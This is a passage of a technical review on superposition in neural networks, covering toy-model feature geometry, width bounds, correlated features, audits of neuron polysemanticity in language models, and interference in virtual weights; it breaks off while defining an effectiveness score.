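The bound doesn't determine how a trained model arranges its features. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to roughly the number of features represented, so dividing 30 by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per feature. As the features became rarer, this average stayed at 1 and then, over a wide range of sparsity, at 1/2, rather than falling smoothly. At 1/2, the features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

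The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at more values, each of which matches a regular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many such shapes can fit in one layer because each occupies only a few dimensions, at right angles to those of the others. Features in different shapes don't interfere, which limits the total interference on any one feature. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of placing repelling charges on a sphere so that their energy is lowest. With equal importances, zero biases and a fixed number of unit directions, minimizing the single-feature loss is a similar packing problem.

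Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the shapes were at least partly specific to their model, and later evidence supports their caution. For instance, Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model tends to form one large block of shared dimensions where the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Unequal features also distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features in a pentagon rarer than the rest, the other four moved towards it. Once it was rare enough, the model dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs.

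Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, compared two ways of training a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong (values multiplied by 6) and 70 were weak (multiplied by 0.2). When each feature was present 10% or 12% of the time, the model kept all 100 under ordinary training, but dropped exactly the 70 weak ones when trained partly on inputs altered to increase the loss. So the training objective can affect the number of features in superposition as well as their arrangement.

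Too little training can produce dimensionalities that look like superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a replication with 20 dimensions that included a control with only 20 features, where every feature can have its own dimension. In the first run, 82% of the features at 99% sparsity still had dimensionalities between 0.1 and 0.9, because the model had few chances to learn from such rare features. The same replication separates two causes of a dimensionality near zero. The feature may have a very short direction because the model dropped it, or a long one that it shares with a great many others.

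### Width and the number of active features

So far we have assumed that at most one or two features are active at once. When k features are active, their cross-talk adds up, and how fast it grows with k explains the different width requirements in the previous section.

The first case is a single linear readout that must work for every possible set of k active features, with values between −1 and 1. If no two directions overlap by more than μ, the cross-talk on any feature is at most kμ, so μ = ε/k is enough to keep the error within ε. Random directions have a largest overlap of μ when the width m is of order (log n)/μ², so a width of order k²(log n)/ε² is enough. This width grows as k² because it scales as 1/μ², and μ must shrink in proportion to 1/k.

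To show that this is nearly the best possible, Garg and colleagues had to rule out cleverer readouts, including ones whose directions differ from the feature directions. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A table with 1s on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. The table of overlaps between readout and feature directions has rank at most m, so if m is too small, some entry off the diagonal exceeds ε/k.
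2. The same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features, so each such subset contains an interfering pair.
3. With so many interfering pairs, a counting theorem from graph theory implies that some feature suffers interference from at least 2k others.
4. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction. An input with exactly those k features active breaks the error limit.

The last step assumes a worst-case input, and most inputs are not that bad. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the cross-talk from k features grows like √k·μ. Keeping this below ε requires a width proportional to k, which gives Vompa's linear formula. In the earlier example, with 100,000 features and 20 active at once, that formula gave about 2,700 dimensions. For the same error and failure rate, the worst-case method with random directions requires about 88,000.

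Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's own ReLU readout when features are either 0 or 1 and the task is only to identify the active ones. With suitably spread directions, the readout succeeds on almost all random inputs with up to about m/log n active features, but it is guaranteed to succeed on every input only up to about √m. One of their examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. Their theorem shows that some choice of biases works for every set of three active features, but none works for every set of four. A bias of −6/7 still correctly identifies one set of six in their illustration.

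Sparse optimisation needs less width than a linear readout because it estimates the features jointly. One standard version finds the feature values that reproduce h exactly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. An optimiser can therefore attribute cross-talk to the feature that caused it, whereas a linear readout is fixed in advance and has to keep the interference from every overlap small enough not to cause errors.

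The width need not grow like k². Recovery is possible in principle as long as no two inputs with k active features give the same activation. The difference between two such inputs has at most 2k nonzero values, so it is enough that every set of 2k feature directions is linearly independent, which can hold in as few as 2k dimensions. Practical recovery algorithms need more dimensions by a logarithmic factor, which gives the classical width on the order of k log(n/k).

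The same expression appears in trained toy models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a critical width at which the ReLU model switches from representing some of its features to representing all of them. This width grows with the average number of active features, and its scaling matches k log(n/k).

### When features occur together

All of these calculations treat the features as independent or the active set as arbitrary. Real features are correlated, so some combinations are active more often than others. For example, "December" occurs with "Christmas" more often than with "August".

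Elhage and colleagues also trained models on features with simple correlations. The models tended to put features that always occur together at right angles. When there wasn't room, they placed such features close together, and with even less room they merged them into one direction. Features that never occur together tended to get opposite directions. In this picture, overlap is still harmful, and correlation only affects where it does the least harm.

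But overlap can also help, as Prieto and colleagues found with "December" and "Christmas". Suppose two words always appear together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71, as in the merger from the phase-change calculation. The readout for the first word is 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2. When both words are present, it is 1, half of it signal and half cross-talk. The squared weights add up to only 1, whereas two separate unit directions would need 2. But if one word appears alone, both readouts are 0.5, when they should be 1 for that word and 0 for the other.

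More generally, if the feature values vary within only m dimensions, a linear model can reconstruct them perfectly, and the cross-talk on each feature is proportional to that feature's value. The earlier proof that linear models never gain from overlap doesn't apply here because it relies on the features being independent.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with the word autoencoders described earlier, a set-up they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. They took words from the WikiText-103 corpus, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, which gave about 1.6 million training inputs whose correlations come from real text. The network is Elhage and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder with every importance set to 1.

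The clearest evidence that interference can help reconstruction comes from comparing a word alone with the same word in context. Given only "Beatles", the network returns almost nothing, but on real passages it reaches an R² above 0.5 for that word. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. If interference were only noise, the word would be easiest to reconstruct alone. "Christmas" alone gets a reading of only 0.2, and words like "December" contribute the rest. The ReLU and a negative bias still suppress "Beatles" in passages that have the right context but lack the word itself, so helpful interference and suppression can both act on the same feature.

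Which one dominates depends on how many dimensions the network has relative to the number of features. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave the network 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year, so that neighbouring months tended to occur together. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle, as in a linear model. With 6 to 10 dimensions, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. With 12, it gave every feature its own dimension and the circle disappeared.

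The text models behaved similarly. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, and with 800 the clusters weakened. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also used to train most language models, brought the clusters back at 800. We would expect this from the two-word example, since filtering needs a total squared weight of about n and the shared arrangement needs only about m.

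However, the clustering of directions by meaning is weak evidence that each direction carries a recoverable feature. Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, clustered with words of related meaning. The network had not stored enough to tell them apart from those words.

### From toy models to language models

The toy models show that gradient descent can produce superposition and why it would do so. Extending these results to language models is a fairly large step. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

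A toy model's loss includes every error in every feature, while a language model's loss depends only on how well it predicts the next token. Interference on a feature that no later layer uses at that point therefore doesn't raise the language model's loss, but a small error on a feature that matters could raise it a lot. Shi and colleagues note that the overlap bounds limit how well a linear readout can reconstruct the features but do not directly limit task performance.

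The bounds also take n as given. They give the minimum overlap among 100,000 unit directions in 4,096 dimensions, but they can't be used to determine whether a layer of that width holds 100,000 features or 3,000. With 3,000, the minimum overlap is zero. Even if a layer has room for a huge number of features, the network may not use it. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it must be doing something other than reading out an exponential number of features one by one.

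Prieto and colleagues' results come closer to language models, because they reproduce the circle of months that other researchers had found there. They saw the same circle in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words that had appeared so far. But that task still rewards storing every word, and circles have other causes. A small network that learns to add numbers modulo 113 also arranges the numbers in circles, because it computes with the sine and cosine of an angle. No two of those numbers occur together more often than any others, and the sine and cosine are ordinary features that a linear probe can read and that need no superposition. A circle in a language model could have either origin. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether its order matches how often the items occur together in the data, and they leave the harder cases in real models to future work.

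## Testing whether neurons in trained networks are in superposition

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained network, so researchers can't calculate the interference between them as they can in a toy model. Researchers first looked for superposition in individual neurons, which they can inspect one at a time.

If every neuron in a layer responds to only one feature, the layer cannot hold more features than neurons, and no two feature directions overlap. Superposition in an MLP layer therefore requires some polysemantic neurons. Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, however, because rotating orthogonal feature directions away from the neuron axes is enough to produce them.

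### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Doubts about whether individual neurons are interpretable predate the term "superposition". *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Szegedy and colleagues examined image models in 2013 and found that single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons.

The best-known polysemantic neuron, also in an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit that seemed to explain how such neurons arise. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. The researchers took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a pattern across neurons that mostly respond to other things, and that later neurons could recover it from the pattern.

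Early attempts to label the neurons of language models also went badly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a one-layer transformer on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project the same year, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of GPT-2's neurons. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*.

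These scores depend on the explanation method as well as the neuron. A neuron with one subtle function and a neuron with five unrelated functions can both score 0 if the explainer is weak.

### Cammarata's reanalysis

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence.

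According to the reanalysis of the car circuit, no later neuron reads the supposed car pattern off the dog neurons. Cammarata attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. This does not strictly rule out superposition under the two-part definition, which only requires that some decoder could recover the feature. But the circuit was persuasive because the network itself seemed to use the pattern, and the reanalysis finds that it does not.

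Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping the model size and training data the same but making architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn. In the last layer, 99% to 100% of the retrained network's neurons are easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. This counts against the view that the original network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons, since the retrained network had the same number.

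The last layer is a fairly favourable place to look for interpretable neurons, though, because it has 1,024 channels and the network sorts images into only 1,000 classes, which leaves little reason to pack features tightly. Better evidence comes from Cammarata, who trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. One neuron covers many kinds of car in a small version, while separate neurons cover specific cars in a larger one. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the small versions should have had many neurons that respond to both cats and cars.

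Some evidence from the original network points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and decomposed some polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. Cammarata attributes polysemanticity to architectural problems that mainly affect late layers, so this result needs another explanation. Superposition may be the cause, but an autoencoder can also split a neuron whose functions are related.

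For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Each of its gated MLP neurons passes one weighted sum through a smooth relative of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

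Cammarata discusses several choices that affect the figures. One is how weak an activation to include. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict rater could count these responses as separate functions. Another is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and included only strong activations. Cammarata treats the single score as a rough indication of the kind of network being studied.

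Counting by poles also misses a form of superposition. If two features share a neuron as an opposite pair, as they often did in the toy models, each pole represents only one feature. A layer of 10,000 neurons could hold 20,000 features this way, and an audit would find no pole that represents more than one. To rule this out, the audit would also have to report how often a neuron's two poles represent unrelated features.

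### Two other ways for a neuron to get several jobs

Cammarata's rival explanation for most of the remaining polysemanticity is recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last unrelated. The idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons* (2021), and Cammarata has since watched neurons develop this way during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they too came to respond to related things.

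A plausible chain of steps that someone thinks up afterwards is weak evidence for this explanation, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough steps. For example, a cat's eyes and a car's headlights are both pairs of round, shiny things at the front. Checkpoints saved during training are much better evidence, because they can show whether the intermediate steps came first.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, which Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. Suppose that training includes an L1 penalty on a layer's activations. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over two neurons, its weights are 0.71 and 0.71 and the penalty is 1.41. If the feature is on a single neuron, the penalty is only 1. Training therefore tends to concentrate each feature on one neuron, usually the one where its random starting weight was largest.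 If two features start with the same largest neuron, they can end up sharing it even when other neurons are free.

The number of such collisions is a birthday problem. With n features and m neurons, the expected number of pairs with the same largest neuron at the start is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is about 5, even though there are ten neurons for every feature. Language models aren't normally trained with an L1 penalty on their neurons, so it is unclear how much of their polysemanticity arises this way.

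The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | What happens with more neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Features that seldom occur together, related or not | Sharing stops once there is room for every feature |
| Incidental polysemanticity | Features that chance put together | Sharing gets rarer but can continue when there is room |
| Recursive generalization | Things linked by a series of small extensions | Broad neurons give way to more specific ones |

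Training the same network from several random starting points would help to distinguish incidental pairings from the results of recursive generalization. Incidental pairings should change from run to run with no pattern in what goes together, while the results of recursive generalization should stay related in every run.

### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) followed Cammarata's essay with a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model has many small MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and a shared expert processes every token.

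They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. They left the shared expert untouched, and inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is counted. If all the neurons are ranked together, the top 12% must be kept to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

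inneratom-ai then held the permitted rise at 2.9% and measured 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of how a large model processes one token would therefore involve a huge number of neurons, even if each were easy to understand.

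These numbers are weak evidence for or against superposition. Superposition occurs in toy models when features are rarely active, so we might expect few neurons in a layer to matter at once with or without superposition.

Comparing neurons with sparse autoencoders is more informative. If a layer packs many features into mixed neurons, an autoencoder that separates them should need fewer units than the neurons do to describe a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as autoencoders, provided that they measured the neurons' activations instead of the MLP's output. This is some evidence against heavy packing, although the autoencoders may just have separated the features poorly.

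Tigges and colleagues next examined how many functions each neuron has. They grouped a neuron's firings by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons they affected, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

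Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which other tests then put to use:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired. This test covered only strong activations.
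- Agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is weaker evidence for the exact description than it sounds, because a vague one such as "places in the western United States" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well. Using passages about Utah instead of random text would make the test harder. The simulation score is better evidence because it requires predicting the activation on each token.

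Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines, in which an arbitrary mixture of neurons replaces a single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 result shows why these baselines are needed. If a random direction also had few modes and a description that predicted it well, the scores would reflect the skill of the agents and the regularity of text, and neurons would have no special status. The 95% and 73% are absolute scores, so judging whether neurons are the right units requires comparing them with the scores for random directions.

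The choice of model may also have helped. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary dense MLPs, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. The router could explain some of this gap, because if it sends mostly legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will look specialised in law. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm in place of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet repeated the test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. Cammarata's impression is that dense and mixture-of-experts models are about equally clean.

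The result also depends on the texts used, because a neuron can have one function on ordinary web text and another on inputs that the sample lacks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations of neurons are most valuable on unusual inputs, where a model might do something unexpected. It suggests testing on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Nobody has yet published a direct test of Cammarata's 90% figure by independent labelling, though inneratom-ai have announced one.

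### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Most of these studies start with the inputs that make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses mainly on the neuron's output. It starts from the fact that an MLP neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, however much its inputs vary.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs it fires on. An automated description of when it fires does not mention the name.

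In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is more direct evidence about superposition than a count of the inputs. If a neuron helps to compute two unrelated features, and each should add its own direction to the residual stream, the neuron's single output vector has to be a mixture of the two directions, and other neurons have to cancel the unwanted part. If MLP layers worked like this throughout, mixed output vectors should be common.

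The test can miss concepts in two ways. It uses a tool called the J-lens to interpret output vectors, and the J-lens might not show a weak second concept. The test also counts "John" as one concept, although the Gospel author and the software have only the name in common. Counting them together is reasonable for predicting the next token, but not for determining whether a layer represents the author separately from the software. That requires looking at the pattern across many neurons.

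The vectors appear to be both readable and useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models with them about as well as with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they need no additional training.

### Linsefors's argument

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (27 November 2026), Linda Linsefors gave a theoretical case for expecting results like these. She believes that a typical transformer uses "superposition-type compression" in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. She uses that term for storing extra features along almost orthogonal directions. The claim applies to well-trained networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression. She gives four reasons for the claim.

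**Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.** An MLP computes new features as well as storing old ones, and its errors feed into the next layer. In *Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, an earlier post that Linsefors co-wrote, the main source of error was signals from active circuits leaking into circuits that should have been inactive. Shi and colleagues review a related result by Adler and Shavit (2024). For certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network that can compute every task needs a wider layer than one that only stores the answers.

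Neural networks can compute in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that takes n yes-or-no features and computes the AND of every pair to within a small error. It needs only n^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and works even if the inputs are in superposition. For 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and n^(2/3) is 100, though the omitted logarithmic factors could make the required number of neurons much larger.

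Training can find such solutions too, at least in a toy model. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a small network trained on the pairwise AND task learned to solve it with every neuron contributing to every output. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training labels. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. The noise argument therefore shows a disadvantage of computing in superposition, but whether a language model would do so anyway remains open.

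The residual stream needs compression more than the MLPs do, because all the layers share one stream, while each MLP has its own neurons and usually more of them than the stream has dimensions. But the MLPs could still need some compression.

Linsefors says correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. A network could remove the noise between layers, as Hänni and colleagues do with error-correcting layers in their deeper constructions, but those layers use neurons that could have done something else. "Probably" is about right, because the answer depends on how many extra features the network gains for each neuron it uses for correction, and nobody has measured that in a language model.

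**A decomposition of a real model's weights found fewer parts than neurons.** Of the four reasons, only this one rests on a trained language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Linsefors co-authored, splits each weight matrix of a small transformer into simple pieces called subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Training favors decompositions that need few subcomponents on any one input. It also tests whether the model still works when an adversary removes the supposedly unneeded ones in the most damaging combination.

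The method can use more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so it could find more computations than neurons. Linsefors reports that the number of MLP subcomponents still in use after training was smaller than the number of neurons. This is decent evidence that the neurons are not in superposition, but it comes from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and much larger models may differ. The conclusion also depends on the method finding every computation. The pressure to use few subcomponents could merge two rare computations into one, which would make the count too low.

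### More facts than neurons

Language models seem to know far more facts than they have neurons, which is an obvious objection to Linsefors. Part of the answer is that storage capacity depends on the number of parameters, not the number of neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MLPs that store facts using a direct formula, without training. These MLPs need on the order of F log F parameters to store F facts, which is the best possible rate and close to what earlier studies measured in language models. A neuron that reads from and writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 8,000 weights. At the F log F rate, ignoring constants, a layer could therefore store hundreds of facts per neuron.

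Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests how neurons can stay interpretable even when a fact depends on many of them. A model might recall a city's country by combining neurons for its region, its language and so on, with no neuron reserved for that city.

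Whether a layer is in superposition depends on what we call a feature. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, each with one clear meaning, and each of the 15,504 possible sets of five neurons represents a different fact. Let h be the layer's activation vector, and let w_i be a direction with a 1 for each of fact i's five neurons and a 0 for the rest. If only one fact is active at a time, w_i · h is 5 for that fact and at most 4 for any other, so ReLU(w_i · h − 4) recovers every fact exactly. If we count the facts as features, the layer has 15,504 recoverable features with overlapping directions in 20 dimensions, which meets both conditions for superposition. There is no superposition if we count the neurons' meanings instead, because the layer then has only 20 features, all at right angles.

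An audit of neurons can rule out arbitrary mixtures of unrelated concepts, but not a code in which readable neurons combine to represent many more specific things. This may explain much of the disagreement between Cammarata and the older view.

### From neurons to the residual stream

Even a perfect one-to-one match between neurons and features would rule out superposition only inside the MLP layers. If a transformer has 36 layers, and each MLP has three times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, the model has 108 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Each neuron writes to the stream along a fixed vector, and at most one in 108 of those vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

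That much overlap still doesn't prove superposition in the stream, because many neurons may write the same concept. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which would make such repetition possible. If all the neurons together wrote fewer independent features than the stream has dimensions, none of those features would have to overlap. Clean neurons can help distinguish superposition from repetition, since their output vectors are natural candidates for feature directions. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the narrow residual stream, where the weights can connect unrelated features.

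## Finding interference in a network's weights

Researchers would like to learn how features affect one another by reading the weights between them, which, unlike activations, stay the same on every input. However, some of those weights reflect only the overlap between features in the residual stream.

### Virtual weights

Two features can have a weight between them even if they belong to distant layers, because every layer adds to the same stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this a virtual weight. Suppose feature s adds x_s w_s to the stream, and a later unit t takes the weighted sum v_t · h, where v_t is the unit's read direction. Feature s contributes (v_t · w_s)x_s to the result. If the signal passes through other matrices on the way, such as those of an attention head, their product M goes in the middle:

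$$U_{ts} = v_t^\top M w_s$$

For example, let three features share a two-dimensional stream, with the write directions

$$w_{\text{French}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{\text{code}} = (0,\ 1), \qquad w_{\text{chess}} = (0.6,\ 0.8).$$

An attention head doubles whatever it copies, so M is twice the identity matrix. A later layer has one unit for each feature, which reads along that feature's own direction. The network only needs each feature to reach its own unit, but the virtual weights are:

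| Reading unit | From "French" | From "code" | From "chess" |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Code | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Chess | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The weight from "chess" to the French unit is 1.2 only because the two directions overlap. Different read directions could redistribute this interference among the weights but couldn't remove it, because any table of weights that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2. A table without interference would have 2s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank 3.

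The unwanted weight may still do no harm. If the French unit has a bias of −1.5 and a ReLU, "chess" alone brings it to −0.3 and the unit stays off, while "French" alone brings it to 0.5. The table would then show a fairly large connection from chess to French that affects the unit's output only when other features are active too.

Unlike overlaps between feature directions, virtual weights have the advantage of not depending on the coordinates chosen for the residual stream.

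### Weight superposition

In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Chris Olah named the general problem weight superposition. Imagine an ideal weight W*_ij from feature j in one layer to feature i in the next, and suppose the network stores all these ideal weights in one small matrix by adding them up along the feature directions. Writing w for directions in the first layer and w′ for directions in the second, the weight we then read off between features l and k is

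$$U_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(w'_k \cdot w'_i)(w_j \cdot w_l)$$

Each ideal weight leaks into the others in proportion to the product of two overlaps, one between the weights' sources and one between their targets. If both overlaps are 0.1, the leak is 1%. If the two weights share a source or a target, that overlap is 1 and the leak rises to 10%.

The sum is only a first approximation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, each of which the network must multiply by 2. The formula adds the two ideal weights to get 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features correctly. This is a problem for recovering the ideal weights by sparse optimisation, which requires the compression to be linear.

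### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal one, where the ideal weights are roughly those that training would find if the features had no bottleneck. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it about the same.

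The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.7. The first definition counts the difference, −0.3, as interference. The second counts the whole weight as real if the network does worse without it. Later work has mostly used the second definition because the first requires training a much larger model.

### The toy experiment

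Olah and colleagues began with the ReLU toy model, using 100 features in 20 dimensions with each feature active 2% of the time. They treated it as a circuit that copies each feature to the output, with virtual weights U = WᵀW. When they trained it from two random starting points, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between runs. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights from latents to output tokens in two small language models.

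Real weights stand out too easily in that model, so the paper also builds a harder one that computes ReLU(Ax − 0.1) for 128 features through 16 dimensions. A is a matrix of ideal weights with eight blocks of 16 features. About a tenth of the entries within the blocks are nonzero, which gives roughly 205 intended weights among 16,384 virtual ones. Real and interference weights overlap in size here, so no size cut-off separates them. The paper reports that it was tricky to choose settings that produced this overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but is weak evidence about how common it is.

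They then compared four cheap ways to pick out the real weights, which they defined as those whose removal raises the loss by more than 0.0001:

- the size of the weight;
- how often its source and target are active together;
- expected attribution, which multiplies the weight by the source's average contribution on inputs where the target is active;
- a version of expected attribution that gives more importance to inputs where the target is strongly active.

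The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the loss effect they captured instead of how many real weights they found. This is probably the better criterion, since many real weights barely affect the loss.

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the harder model but kept the matrix that compresses the features fixed during training. They learned a score for each virtual weight by gradient descent. At each step, their method picks a random number, keeps approximately that many of the top-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss. The learned scores were far better at finding the intended weights than the scores that take little compute. Keeping only the top-scoring weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so some interference weights in the toy model increase the loss.

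Arora and colleagues also object to removing one weight at a time because it misses joint effects. If the contributions of two weights into the same unit always cancel, removing either one alone does damage, so both look important even though removing both changes nothing.

### A one-layer language model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a tiny but real language model. It has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and they trained it on English text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, then multiplied out every path between the model's inputs, latents and outputs. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens of the vocabulary and 1,024 positions in the text. The outputs are logits, the scores the model turns into probabilities for the next token.

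| Path | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit | 21 million |
| Input to latent | 21 million |
| Latent to logit | 17 million |
| Input through a head to logit | 84 million |
| Input through a head to latent | 84 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score | 105 million |

This turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original because Turner and colleagues add the transcoder's error back as a separate term, which they do not score.

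One clear example of interference occurs in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so whenever this weight changes the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Both ends of the weight are tokens, so the example doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. This is also a rare case where we know a trained language model's features and can count them. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions to represent them, so many token directions must overlap.

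Turner and colleagues argue that a harmful virtual weight would have no reason to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. That is plausible, but the loss was still falling when they stopped training, so more training might have shrunk some of the harmful weights. Training the full table of token-to-token weights directly, for the same number of steps, would help show whether these weights are large because they can't be set separately or because training stopped too early.

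### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12 \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

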